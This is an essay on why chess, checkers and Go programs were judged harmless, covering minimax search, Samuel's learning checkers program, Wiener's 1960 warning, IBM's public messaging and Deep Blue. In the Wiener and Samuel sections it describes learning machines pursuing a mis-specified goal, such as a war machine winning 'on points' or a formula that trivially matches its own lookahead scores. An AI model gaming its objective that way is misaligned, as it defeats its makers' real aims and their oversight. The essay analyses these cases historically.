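# Narrow superhuman AI: why chess and Go machines were judged harmless, and how that judgement affected views of AI progress

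## What a narrow system is, and why it was thought harmless

A narrow AI system performs one task, or a small set of tasks, and cannot do others. A general AI system can learn or perform a wide range of tasks. Narrow systems have been beating people for decades. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, IBM's Watson beat two of the strongest players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016. After wins like these, many experts reassured the public that the machine could do nothing except play its game, so it gave no reason for alarm. This narrowness argument combines claims about the machine, about how much its success reveals about general AI, and about whether AI as a whole deserves concern. A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others.

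A pocket calculator is the simplest example of a narrow system that is also superhuman, meaning better than the best human at its task. It does long division better than anyone, yet nobody fears it. Wilks (2019) argued in a Gresham College lecture that speed alone cannot be what people mean by superintelligence, since very fast calculators have existed for decades.

Chess programs are a more impressive example of the same thing, because they play better than any human but cannot do other tasks, such as adding up a shopping bill. Elo ratings measure players' strength and are calculated from game results, so that the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives a rating of 3643 for the best chess program of 2024 and 2882 for Magnus Carlsen in 2014, the highest any human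 has reached. That gap implies that the program would take 98.8% of the points against him, though this figure is approximate because chess programs earn their ratings mostly by playing each other.

A system's skill at a task is separate from the breadth of tasks it can do. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) describes a popular way to rate the two separately, devised by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind. A system is competent at a task if it outperforms more than half of people, expert above 90%, virtuoso above 99%, and superhuman if it outperforms everyone. On this scale, AlphaGo is superhuman at Go and not competent at anything else. The version of the scale in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) puts Deep Blue and AlphaGo one level lower, at virtuoso, and reserves "superhuman" for later programs such as AlphaZero and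 Stockfish.

A more serious objection to dividing systems into narrow and general is that breadth comes in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the division for this reason and proposed five levels instead. The criticism is fair, since a program that plays chess, Go and shogi is broader than Deep Blue but still useless for nearly everything else. But the machines that prompted the narrowness argument were so narrow that the two-way division describes them well enough.

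*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, compares such machines to animals. Deep Blue could not even play checkers, let alone drive a car. Similarly, a bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but neither can do the other's work, while a human can learn to do both by watching them.

### How a chess program chooses a move

Checkers and chess programs, and one part of AlphaGo, rely on game-tree search. The program lists the moves open to it, then the opponent's possible replies to each, then its own answers to those replies, and so on to some depth. These sequences form a tree, and at the end of each branch an evaluation function, which is a formula or a neural network, scores how good the position is for one side. A crude formula for chess counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a knight or bishop and 1 for a pawn, and subtracts the opponent's total from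 the program's.

Suppose the program can play A or B, and the opponent has two replies to each.

| Program's move | Opponent's reply | Score for the program |
|---|---|---|
| A | first reply | +9 |
| A | second reply | −5 |
| B | first reply | +2 |
| B | second reply | +1 |

Move A might win a queen, and it even has the better average (+2 against +1.5). But the opponent chooses the reply, and a good opponent will choose the one that is worst for the program. So A is worth −5, B is worth +1, and the program plays B. This rule is called minimax, because it takes the minimum over the opponent's replies and then the maximum over the program's own moves:

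max( min(9, −5), min(2, 1) ) = max(−5, 1) = 1

In a deeper tree, the program starts from the scores at the ends and works back, alternating the two steps, until it reaches the move it has to make now.

The number of possible positions grows too quickly for a program to examine them all. If each side always has 30 moves to choose from, two moves by each side lead to 30⁴, or 810,000, positions, and three moves by each side lead to 729 million. The program has to stop somewhere and rely on the evaluation function, and much of the engineering goes into skipping branches that cannot affect the result. People commonly, and often dismissively, use "brute force" to describe programs whose strength comes mainly from examining very many positions.

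The minimax rule is not specific to chess, but the code that generates legal moves and the evaluation function are, so people have to write or train new ones for each new game. The method also needs fixed rules, a definite end, and an opponent whose options the program can list, conditions that very little paid work meets.

Deep Blue's programmers did not choose its moves, so the popular reassurance that computers only do what their programmers tell them does not show that it was harmless. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that entering a good move for every position by hand would have required an impossibly large table. The resulting program also could not have played better than its programmers, none of whom was a world champion. They gave up the ability to predict particular moves but remained confident that the moves would steer the game towards a win. A chess program can surprise its makers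 completely and still be safe, so the case for its harmlessness has to rest on something other than predictability.

### The premises and the three conclusions

Spelled out, the narrowness argument runs like this:

1. The system does one thing.
2. Its method does not carry over to other tasks.
3. To do serious harm a system needs broad competence, goals of its own, or reach into the world, and this system has none of these.
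4. So there is no cause for alarm.

The last line leaves open what the alarm would be about. People have used the argument to conclude that this machine is harmless, that we can learn little about general AI from its success, and that AI as a whole is not a concern.

The conclusion that the machine is harmless depends on the premise that it does one thing and the premise about what harm requires, not on whether its method would work elsewhere. The case is very strong for a chess program, which only produces moves, but more because the program lacks reach than because it is narrow. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a bank whose software recommends which mortgage applications to approve. The software never sees an applicant's race, yet its approval rate for black applicants keeps falling, perhaps because it has picked up on addresses in poor districts. That system is about as narrow as a chess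 program, and it hurts people because the bank acts on its output. The requirement of "goals of its own" can also be challenged, and Steve Omohundro's thought experiment about a chess-playing robot is the best-known attempt.

Narrowness makes a system somewhat safer, even when the system can affect the outside world. The designers of a nuclear reactor can list what might go wrong inside it, such as a failed valve or an overheating core, and prepare for each. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that a general system poses a different kind of problem, because it would act in situations that nobody could list beforehand.

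The conclusion that a narrow system's success is weak evidence about general AI depends on how the system works, not on whether it is harmful. Chess gave this conclusion some support. Researchers once argued that serious progress on such a complex game would inevitably yield techniques for real-world problems, but *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) rejects this claim.

"Method", though, can mean the finished program, which never transfers, or the ideas behind it, which sometimes do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* treats learning and search, driven by large amounts of computation, as the foundation of current AI, and cites large language models and the line of work that produced AlphaGo as breakthroughs built on them. So AlphaGo could be useless at everything except Go even if some of the ideas behind it were steps towards general systems. The premise about method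 needs checking for each machine, because the answer may differ between Deep Blue and AlphaGo.

The harmlessness of chess programs does not show that AI as a whole is no concern. That conclusion also requires a forecast that other AI systems, including ones nobody has built yet, will be harmless too, or that dangerous ones are too far off to matter. This forecast needs its own evidence. The claim that chess has little bearing on general AI doesn't provide it, because a win at chess would then be poor evidence of whether general AI is near or distant.

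In October 2016 the White House published the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In a passage that Robotics Law Journal (2016) reprinted, the council described a "broad chasm" between narrow and general AI and wrote that attempts to cross it by expanding narrow solutions had made little headway over decades. Following the consensus of private-sector experts, it put general AI decades away. Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* (2016) quoted its conclusion that worries about a distant superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". This advice depends on the forecast, not on the harmlessness of any one machine, so it is about as reliable as the forecast.

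The computer scientist Adnan Darwiche based his argument more closely on the machines themselves. Darwiche (2017), in *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?*, held that neural networks had succeeded at a selected class of commercial tasks by fitting functions to data, and that this was "nothing close to a breakthrough that justifies worrying about doomsday scenarios". He still expected AI to have real effects on jobs and safety, which he compared to those of autopilots and cash machines and wanted regulators to deal with. A footnote records a remark by his colleague Mike Wellman that the success of these networks had surprised people, so advances can come suddenly and people should be prepared. This remark is in tension with the main text, because if experts did not foresee the last advance, their lack of worry about the next one is less reassuring.

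### The first-step fallacy

The strongest support for treating narrow successes as weak evidence comes from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. In the early 1960s two AI researchers, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, wrote that existing programs stood at the low end of a continuum of intelligence, and that nobody had ever shown an insurmountable hurdle further along it. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) rewrote their passage in the voice of a fifteenth-century alchemist, replacing programs with metals and human intelligence with the philosopher's stone. The argument sounds just as plausible for alchemy, because alchemists had real early successes, such as distilling quicksilver from what looked like dirt, and nobody had proved that they would fail. Dreyfus also compared this kind of progress to that of a man climbing a tree to reach the moon, who can measure steady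 progress until he gets to the top of the tree.

Dreyfus later called this mistake the first-step fallacy, a name he borrowed from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. It means treating any success on a limited task as progress towards general intelligence. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell put it first among four errors that make AI researchers overconfident, and collected examples. Commentators hailed Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, IBM called Watson "a first step into cognitive systems", and others described GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, as a step towards general intelligence. Dreyfus and Mitchell both identify the overlooked obstacle as common sense, the background knowledge that people use without noticing.

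This is logically right, because distance covered is evidence of getting closer only if the path leads to the goal. But the alchemy parody doesn't show that the path leads elsewhere, and to argue that, Dreyfus had to say where computers would get stuck. He sorted intelligent activities into four areas and expected computers to do well in two of them, which included rote association, tic-tac-toe and checkers. He put chess and Go in a third, which he thought computers could manage only to a small extent. He put translating natural language and recognising varied or distorted patterns in the fourth, which he called "totally intractable" for digital computers. He thought progress there would need an entirely different sort of machine, for which the only prototype was the human brain.

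Digital computers have since done all of these things, so the map was wrong, and badly so about the most important part. But the warning about the inference does not depend on the map. Dreyfus noted that people eventually turned lead into gold and touched the moon, after they had changed their methods. The fallacy concerns whether a given method leads to the goal, so a sceptic cannot use it to show that the goal is unreachable or even far away.

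Mitchell's examples, all publicised as "first steps", have also turned out differently from one another. Deep Blue led to little outside chess. GPT-3 looks like a real step. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* lists it among early systems with basic ability in translation, question answering and arithmetic, and describes successors such as GPT-4 that added coding, mathematics and the understanding of images. GPT-3 differed from the other examples because it could already do several unrelated things, which anyone could have checked at the time.

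### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers could fairly easily reach adult level at checkers or on intelligence tests, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was difficult or impossible. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, summarised this as "easy things are hard". Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, compares multiplying two ten-digit numbers in one's head, which is hard for a person, with drawing a box around each cat in a photograph, which is easy. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but did not match people at picking out the cats until the 2010s.

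A match against a champion measures a machine on a human scale of difficulty. A machine that wins at chess may be unable to do any of the tasks people find easier, such as recognising a cat. It is natural to assume that it can, because a person who can beat a world chess champion can do those tasks too. When DeepMind's researchers called Go one of the "most challenging of domains", the psychologist Gary Marcus replied that charades is harder for a machine, since it takes acting, language and a grasp of what other people are thinking.

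Moravec's explanation was that sensing and moving have evolved over a billion years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and seems difficult only because humans are not yet good at it. Many researchers repeat both the observation and the explanation as settled fact. But the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's 2026 essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* reports that nobody has ever tested the claim. A fair test would need a sample of all tasks, including those that are easy for both people and computers, such as judging how bright an image is, and those that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts. Researchers leave these out because they find them dull or hopeless. The remaining tasks are either easy for people and hard for machines, such as football, or the reverse, such as searching the web. This selection produces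 an inverse relationship even if there is none across all tasks.

Narayanan's criticism seriously weakens the paradox as a way to predict what AI will do next. Researchers used to cite computer vision as a standard example of a hard problem, but around 2012 deep learning (training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data) improved it dramatically within a short time. He thinks people are wrong to feel reassured about robotics now on the same grounds.

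A weaker claim is enough for the narrowness argument, however. Erdil claims only that human difficulty "at best weakly correlates" with difficulty for machines. If so, we can't conclude that a machine that beats the champion must be nearly able to do everything else. By the same reasoning, machines' failure at something any child can do is no sign that they will go on failing for long.

### The AI effect

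A less flattering explanation of why experts kept dismissing these machines is the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The historian Pamela McCorduck wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, "there was a chorus of critics to say, 'that's not thinking'". The roboticist Rodney Brooks complained similarly in 2002 that once people understand how a system works, they call it just computation. If the AI effect explains the dismissals, critics said "it's only narrow" more out of habit than because of anything they had learned about Deep Blue, and they would have said something similar about any machine.

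*Measuring Intelligence through Games* lists arithmetic, memory capacity, chess and theorem proving as former indicators of human intelligence that fell out of use once machines did better at them. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, gives a good reason for dropping chess. No human is born knowing the game, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, which will also help with other tasks. A chess program's skill comes from the general intelligence of the engineers who wrote it. On this view, chess was always a sound test for people but not for machines, and this became clear only after a machine played it well.

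Chollet's reply is persuasive for chess because we can check it. The old test rested on the prediction that a machine that played great chess could also do much else, and Deep Blue could not play checkers. Critics are justified in dropping a test when such a prediction fails, but they are moving the goalposts if they drop it after a machine passes and also turns out to be good at neighbouring tasks.

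An objection written before the machine won deserves more trust than one that appeared the week after. Dreyfus does rather well by this standard, since he published a table of what computers would and would not manage, which later readers can check. So does a critic who replaces the discarded test with another and says beforehand what a pass would show. Chollet treats this as a matter of validity, and asks the makers of a test to state which broad abilities a success would demonstrate. He adds that the tasks must be new to both the system and its developers. In the 1960s a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests, but its author had first worked out the puzzles' abstract form. The score therefore reflected the author's ability more than the program's, and a critic could discount it without changing the standard.

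Tests can also get easier. Darwiche recalls that early researchers in machine translation measured how far a system fell short of perfect, because their main customers were intelligence agencies and a bad translation could set off a political crisis. By 2017 the main use was reading foreign web pages, and a translation that conveyed the gist counted as a success. Anyone who accuses sceptics of changing the standards for AI should therefore check whether enthusiasts have changed them too.

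Some researchers now try to set the standard for general AI in advance. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes tracking progress across a taxonomy of human cognitive abilities, so that no single game or exam can stand in for the rest. This makes the AI effect easier to notice, because a critic who dismisses a system that meets the standard for most of these abilities will have to name the one that is missing.

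## Samuel's checkers program and IBM's answer to public fear, 1956 to 1970

People were arguing over whether game-playing machines should worry anyone decades before such machines were superhuman. On 24 February 1956 Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, demonstrated on television a checkers program that improved with practice. In July 1959 he reported in IBM's research journal that a computer could learn, in only 8 or 10 hours of machine time, to play better checkers than the person who had programmed it. Top players could still beat the program easily, but the result contradicted the common belief that a machine can't outdo its maker. Within months the mathematician Norbert Wiener was citing machines of this kind as evidence that people could lose control of what they build.

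### How the program learned

Samuel's program chose its moves by searching the game tree with the minimax rule. It usually looked at least three moves ahead, counting each side's move separately, and went deeper when a capture was coming. Samuel estimated that searching the whole game would take 10²¹ centuries, even at three choices per nanosecond. The program therefore depended on its evaluation function, and Samuel tried two ways of improving that function with experience.

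One was rote learning, in which the program stored positions it had met, along with the scores it had worked out for them by looking ahead. If a three-move search ended at a stored position whose score had itself come from a three-move search, the program was in effect looking six moves ahead while searching only three. After storing about 53,000 positions, it played good openings and recognised most won and lost endings, but its middle game had hardly improved. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice and thought it would need at least twenty times as many positions to do much better.

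The other method, which caused the stir, changed the evaluation function itself. The function was a weighted sum:

score = piece advantage + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₆x₁₆

Each x compares the two sides on one feature of the position, such as how their pieces are spread around one of the board's diagonals, and each w is that feature's weight. Samuel gave the program a list of 38 features, and it used 16 at a time. He did not tell it how much each feature mattered, or even whether more of it was good or bad.

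To find the weights, the program compared its score for a position with the score it got a move later by looking ahead. If it had scored the position at +2 and the later search gave +6, the first score was probably too low. The features that had counted in its favour deserved more weight, and those that had counted against it deserved less. A single comparison is weak evidence, so the program kept a running correlation C for each feature:

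new C = old C + (s − old C) / N

Here s is +1 if the feature pointed in the same direction as the error and −1 if it pointed the other way. N started at 16 and rose in steps to 256 as the program gained experience. With N at 16, one more match with the error's direction would raise a correlation of 0.5 to only about 0.53. The program then turned correlations into weights. The feature with the highest correlation got the maximum weight, and one with a third of that correlation got an eighth of the weight. If a correlation became negative, the program reversed the feature's sign. It moved features that kept ranking last back to the reserve list and replaced them with others.

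Most of the practice came from self-play between two versions of the program, which Samuel called Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. When Alpha had lost several games, usually three, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to shake it out of a dead end. The first 28 games went like this:

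| Games | Alpha won | Alpha lost | Quality of play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 3 | 4 | extremely poor |
| 8–14 | 6 | 1 | improving, still rather bad |
| 15–21 | 5 | 2 | "tricky but beatable", according to fairly good amateurs |
| 22–28 | 2 | 5 | "a better-than-average player" |

Alpha's worst results came when it was playing its best checkers, because Beta had improved as well. Wins in self-play are therefore a poor measure of strength, and the ratings in the last column are the judgements of Samuel and the people who played against the program. Samuel then changed the method and began a second series. In the first 28 games, Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6, and the weights were much more stable. The program still had odd gaps after those games. For example, it had not learned to win with two kings against one when the lone king was in a double corner.

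Samuel had chosen a narrow design on purpose. He expected that training a randomly connected network with rewards and punishments would eventually lead to general-purpose learning machines. But the networks anyone could build then were tiny compared with an animal's brain, so he chose a more efficient approach, which "requires reprogramming for each new application". The program was useless for anything but checkers, though Samuel thought its learning principles would apply to many other situations.

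That expectation was reasonable. IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* credits Samuel's principles with laying the groundwork for the company's later advances, including TD-Gammon, a 1992 backgammon program. It used a neural network and learned from about 300,000 games against itself. It then won 19 of 38 games at a World Cup event, far better than any earlier backgammon program.

### Wiener's warning

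Wiener, a professor at MIT, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In a December 1959 lecture, printed in the journal *Science* in May 1960, he attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. People took this to mean that a machine must always stay under its maker's control, so they dismissed talk of danger.

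Wiener (1960) began his case in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* with the checkers machines. He wrote that they could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, which was slower than Samuel had claimed. People had fixed the list of features in advance, but the machines adjusted the weighting of those features themselves and produced unforeseen tactics. Wiener therefore thought they had escaped from the "completely effective control" of the person who made them.

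Wiener then granted that people might in principle understand any machine eventually. But machines act much faster than people, so a machine may finish its task before people understand it, just as a driver who reacts too slowly may hit a wall before braking.

An off switch also doesn't help if nobody knows when to use it. Wiener compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which the muscles work but the patient cannot feel where his limbs are, and so cannot stand. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner can stop it at any time, but he goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that nobody is buying the bottles.

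Wiener then applied this to nuclear war, where he thought it quite likely that learning machines would be used to decide when to launch a nuclear attack. Nobody could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, because the experience would probably wipe out humanity first, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning those games differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" and sacrifice everything else, including the nation's survival. Wiener concluded that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt in time must be certain that they have given it the goal they want, not "a colorful imitation" of it.

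Wiener argued that people would use the checkers machine's kind of learning in machines that could do damage, though he did not think the checkers machine itself was dangerous. The war machine in his example is also narrow, since it only plans a war. It is dangerous because somebody has connected it to weapons. It needs no broad competence and no goals beyond the one its makers gave it, so the argument that narrow systems are harmless does not apply to it.

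Wiener's argument is weakest where it moves from checkers to war. A checkers machine can play thousands of games under the exact rules by which people will judge it, whereas a war game is a guess about how a war would go. His argument depends on people trusting a machine trained on war games despite this, and acting on its decisions without checking them. He gave reasons to fear this, mainly the speed of the machines, but could not point to a case where it had happened.

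### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered in *Science* that September. In passages collected in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. Apart from the occasional malfunction, he wrote, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In his view, any intentions a machine seems to have are its programmer's, or are derived from them by rules the programmer wrote, and it can do nothing until somebody has told it how to proceed. He argued that anyone who believes otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

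Samuel was now stating the belief that Wiener had set out to refute, even though his own program seemed to be a clear counterexample. In any ordinary sense, it had produced something he had not put in. Samuel had not given the program good weights, because he did not know them. After 13 or 14 games in the second series, he found that many of the features had started with the wrong sign and that the program had corrected them.

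Samuel could truthfully answer that he had put in the procedure that produced the weights, but the slogan would then be true of any program, including a disastrous one. His "subsidiary intentions" are no more reassuring, because the programmer never writes them down and may not foresee them.

Samuel's claim that machines have no will does not address Wiener's argument. Wiener told stories about genies and magic wishes because the magic in them grants wishes literally. In one, a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. The war machine that wins on points likewise has no will of its own and follows its instructions exactly.

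Samuel had the stronger argument about control, at least for his own program. He could stop it, restore earlier weights or change its list of features whenever he liked, and it could not alter the piece-advantage term, which defined its task. Like Deep Blue's programmers after him, he had given up only the ability to predict his program's choices. That is a much smaller loss than Wiener suggested when he wrote of machines escaping their makers.

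The 1959 paper also contains two small examples of the problem that worried Wiener. Samuel noted that if he reversed the sign of the piece-advantage term, the program would try to lose its pieces, and practice would only make it play "a better and better give-away game". The other example is in a footnote. The program adjusted its weights so that its score for a position would match the score it found by looking further ahead. If the formula only counted the squares on the board, the two scores would always match, since the number never changes, but the formula would be useless for playing checkers. Samuel anticipated this and prevented it by forcing the program to include piece advantage.

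A learning program will optimize whatever measure of success it has, as Wiener feared, but a programmer who understands the task can sometimes spot a bad measure in advance, as Samuel did. It helped that checkers is simple and that losing a game does no harm. Even if Samuel had missed the mistake, he would have noticed it as soon as the program played badly, whereas people running a war machine might not discover such a mistake until there was a war.

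Samuel was confident even though he expected machines to move beyond narrow tasks. In a 1962 paper, he predicted that people would build or program machines that could "outperform man in most forms of mental activity", but nobody yet knew how to write the programs. He later read out a short passage from that paper in *A.I. Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going* (Samuel, 1983). *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), in *Fortune* magazine, reported that the checkers program now beat Samuel consistently, and that he foresaw programs that would rewrite their own rules and design more powerful machines. Samuel argued that people would still be on top because they would have to understand all this before they could make a machine do it.

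Samuel allowed one exception, a machine as complex as the brain, which might act independently of people. Because so little was known about how the brain is wired, he thought building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. This was the weakest part of his case, because training a network by reward and punishment, an alternative he had set aside in 1959, does not require anyone to know the wiring first. Today's large neural networks are trained in this general way, and their makers only partly understand how they work.

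The psychologist Ulric Neisser, whom Burck also quoted, saw the narrowness of computers as a reason to worry. "If machines really thought as men do," Neisser said, they would be no more frightening than men, but their intelligence was shallow and single-minded. That does no harm in technical work, where success is easy to define, but it matters a great deal in social or military decisions, where people expect a human decision-maker to do the right thing even in circumstances nobody planned for. Burck replied that the warnings rested on supposition, and that a company which left its judgement to a machine would lose out to smarter competitors. That is a fair answer for business, where a firm can fail without ruining everyone else, but it does not apply to nuclear weapons.

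Two decades later, Samuel thought events had settled the matter. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later view of automation "an almost paranoid obsession" and his fears largely unjustified. Computers had done a great deal of good by then, but Wiener had warned about fast learning machines with power over important decisions. Such machines barely existed, so twenty years without a disaster was little evidence against his warning. In the 1983 talk, Samuel himself complained that learning was still hardly noticeable in AI systems.

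### The game against Robert Nealey

The program's reputation soon exceeded its ability. In 1961 the researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman asked Samuel for a chapter for their book *Computers and Thought*, with an appendix on the program's best game. Samuel wanted a strong opponent and chose Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut, whom the program beat in 1962. IBM's *Research News* described Nealey as a former state champion and "one of the nation's foremost players".

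Nealey was neither, according to the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer, whose 1997 account appears in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*. He did not win the Connecticut title until 1966 and never played in the leading national events. Schaeffer analysed the game with Chinook, a much stronger checkers program of the 1990s. The position was a draw until Nealey's sixteenth move, when he moved the last piece guarding his back row and let the program gain a king without a sacrifice. The program later made a serious mistake, on a move that Samuel's notes praised as a masterstroke, but Nealey missed the chance to draw. Nealey nevertheless said that the machine had played the ending perfectly and that no human had given him such competition in an ending since 1954.

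The program did worse in later games. The following year it played Nealey six more times by post, losing one game and drawing five. In 1966 Samuel took it to the world championship match between Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, where it played four games against each of them and lost all eight. IBM now calls Nealey a "self-described" master and the program's later record against people "mixed", although it won none of these 14 games.

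By then many people believed that computers had solved checkers. Solving a game means working out the result when both sides play perfectly, which is far more than beating one opponent. In 1965 the mathematician Richard Bellman predicted that checkers would be solved within ten years, and magazines of the late 1970s reported that computers were already unbeatable. When Schaeffer asked an official of Canada's main science funding agency in 1992 why it had rejected a proposal for research on checkers, the official began, "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?" Checkers was not solved until 2007, when Schaeffer's group proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

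Schaeffer had a stake in correcting the story because he had lost funding over it, but the moves of the game and the eight losses of 1966 support his correction. His description of the public reaction to Nealey's defeat, in which "electronic monsters" threaten human superiority, has less support. He wrote it as a parody and quoted no newspapers from the time.

### IBM's response

At first the program was good publicity. IBM's president, Thomas Watson, had it shown to shareholders and predicted that the share price would rise fifteen points. Schaeffer reports that it did, though he does not show that checkers was the reason.

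According to Pamela McCorduck's *Machines Who Think* (1979), stockholders at a meeting challenged Watson to explain why IBM was wasting money on playing games. Sales executives worried that customers would find the machines so "psychologically threatening" that they would refuse to buy them. IBM therefore ran a hard-sell campaign that presented the computer as nothing more than a "quick moron". The campaign helped to popularise the claim that a machine can do only what people tell it to do, which Ada Lovelace had made in the nineteenth century when writing about Charles Babbage's planned computer. McCorduck's account appears in *Human Ambivalence Toward AI*, an article from NCCU, a university in Taiwan.

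IBM's stockholders saw the game programs as a waste of time, while its customers saw them as a threat. Calling the computer a moron answered only the customers. It was also misleading about IBM's own research, since Samuel's program had found weights that nobody had specified. Samuel used much the same saying in his reply to Wiener, but there is no evidence that IBM asked him to write the reply.

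Public unease about computers is the easiest part of this story to believe. Burck listed three common fears in 1964: that computers would cause mass unemployment, that they would make people inferior, and that people would hand over important decisions to them. Samuel also confirmed from experience that IBM's management "did not take kindly" to an engineer spending company time on checkers, so he did much of the work in his own time and ran the program at night, sometimes on four large computers at once. He admitted that he had added the learning feature partly to make the project look respectable.

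The "quick moron" campaign itself is less certain. McCorduck's account is specific and plausible, but it appeared about twenty years later, and the passage gives no date and quotes no advertisement or sales memo. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" and had worked at IBM, offers some support. In *An Interview with John McCarthy* (Aspray, 1989), he recalled the company's slogan "data processing, not computing" and thought IBM wanted its machines to look familiar and unfrightening to businesses. His recollection fits McCorduck's account but does not confirm the campaign.

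McCarthy also told Aspray that in 1959 there was a "purge" of AI at IBM in which "everything was wiped out", and that the company did no official AI work again until 1983. He attributed this to a philosopher at IBM who thought that AI could never work and, "allegedly", to the fear that machines as smart as people were bad for the company's image. In *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), McCarthy gives the same dates, but warns that he is relying on memory, without interviews or documents. Both accounts come from McCarthy, and he was repeating what he had heard about the motive.

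*Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, a history chapter published by the National Academies Press, mentions an internal IBM report from about 1960 that strongly opposed broad support for AI. This would be the best evidence of a deliberate retreat, but the chapter gives no source for the report and draws little on archives. According to the chapter, work on checkers and chess continued.

Other facts show that "everything was wiped out" is too strong. IBM's own journal published Samuel's paper in the year of the supposed purge. The program played its postal games against Nealey from IBM's research centre, and in 1966 IBM sponsored the world championship match on condition that the players also played the program. Burck described Samuel in 1964 as a consultant to IBM's director of research, which also casts doubt on NCCU's statement that he left to join the company's competitors in Europe.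 National Academies Press reports that IBM and other companies kept investing in speech recognition after the government cut its programme in the 1970s.

IBM most likely stopped backing AI as a field but tolerated individual projects, especially ones it could describe as something else. It likewise later denied that Deep Blue, its most famous game program, was AI.

### Two beliefs about computers

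In a national survey published in 1970, Robert Lee found two separate beliefs among the public, that the computer is a useful tool and that it is an autonomous thinking machine. His finding gives reason to doubt that a campaign presenting the computer as a simple tool can calm people, since they could accept that description and still see the computer as a rival mind. Researchers in Australia followed up the survey in 1983.

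If the beliefs are separate, one person can hold both, rather than sitting at one point on a scale from approval to fear. IBM could have fully convinced a customer that a computer would do the payroll faster, and the customer might still have found the machine just as unsettling as before.

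## Chess and Deep Blue, 1950 to 1997

Many people thought that playing chess well took a great mind, though few thought this of checkers. For almost fifty years, researchers had suspected that a machine would need much broader intelligence to play the best chess. IBM's Deep Blue tested that belief in May 1997, when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

### Why chess seemed to need general intelligence

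*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, by the mathematician Claude Shannon (1950), was the first article on the subject. Shannon conceded that a chess program might have no practical use, but hoped that it would "act as a wedge" in attacking more important problems. He listed machines that might soon follow, including ones to route telephone calls, translate between languages, orchestrate a melody and make strategic decisions in simplified military operations. He thought chess was a good place to start because its rules and goal are exact, and because people generally believe that playing it well takes thought. If a machine could play well, people would have to either admit that machines can think or "further restrict our concept of 'thinking'", though Shannon did not say which they should do.

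In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, by the historian Nathan Ensmenger (2011), quotes this line from a later paper, published in 1973. It also points out that the three considered a chess program valuable only as a "deliberate attempt to simulate human thought processes". A program that won in some other way would not have met that condition.

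In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no chess program would be able to beat every human player. He thought any program that good would have general intelligence and be as moody as a person. It might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. The computer scientist Ernest Davis quotes the passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* and recalls finding it far-fetched even in 1979.

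When asked at a press conference in January 1988 whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000, Kasparov answered "No way" (Scientific American, 1990). Ten months later Deep Thought, a forerunner of Deep Blue, beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen at a tournament in California. After winning a two-game match against Deep Thought in 1989, Kasparov said that a computer that could beat the world champion could also read the best books, write the best plays and know everything about history and literature, which he considered impossible. Hoekenga (2007), in *Mind over Machine*, quotes the remark and notes that no computer could do those things even ten years after Kasparov's defeat.

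These beliefs were a natural generalisation from a poor sample. Every excellent chess player anyone had met was a person, who could also read books and hold conversations. Nobody had seen great chess skill without general intelligence, so nobody could tell whether the skill required that intelligence or had simply always come with it.

AI researchers used the association when it suited them. After Hubert Dreyfus mocked a chess program that had lost to a ten-year-old, they arranged for him to play MacHack, an MIT program, which beat him soundly. A newsletter for AI researchers celebrated the result. Dreyfus had never claimed to be a good player, and Ensmenger rightly calls his defeat irrelevant to his critique.

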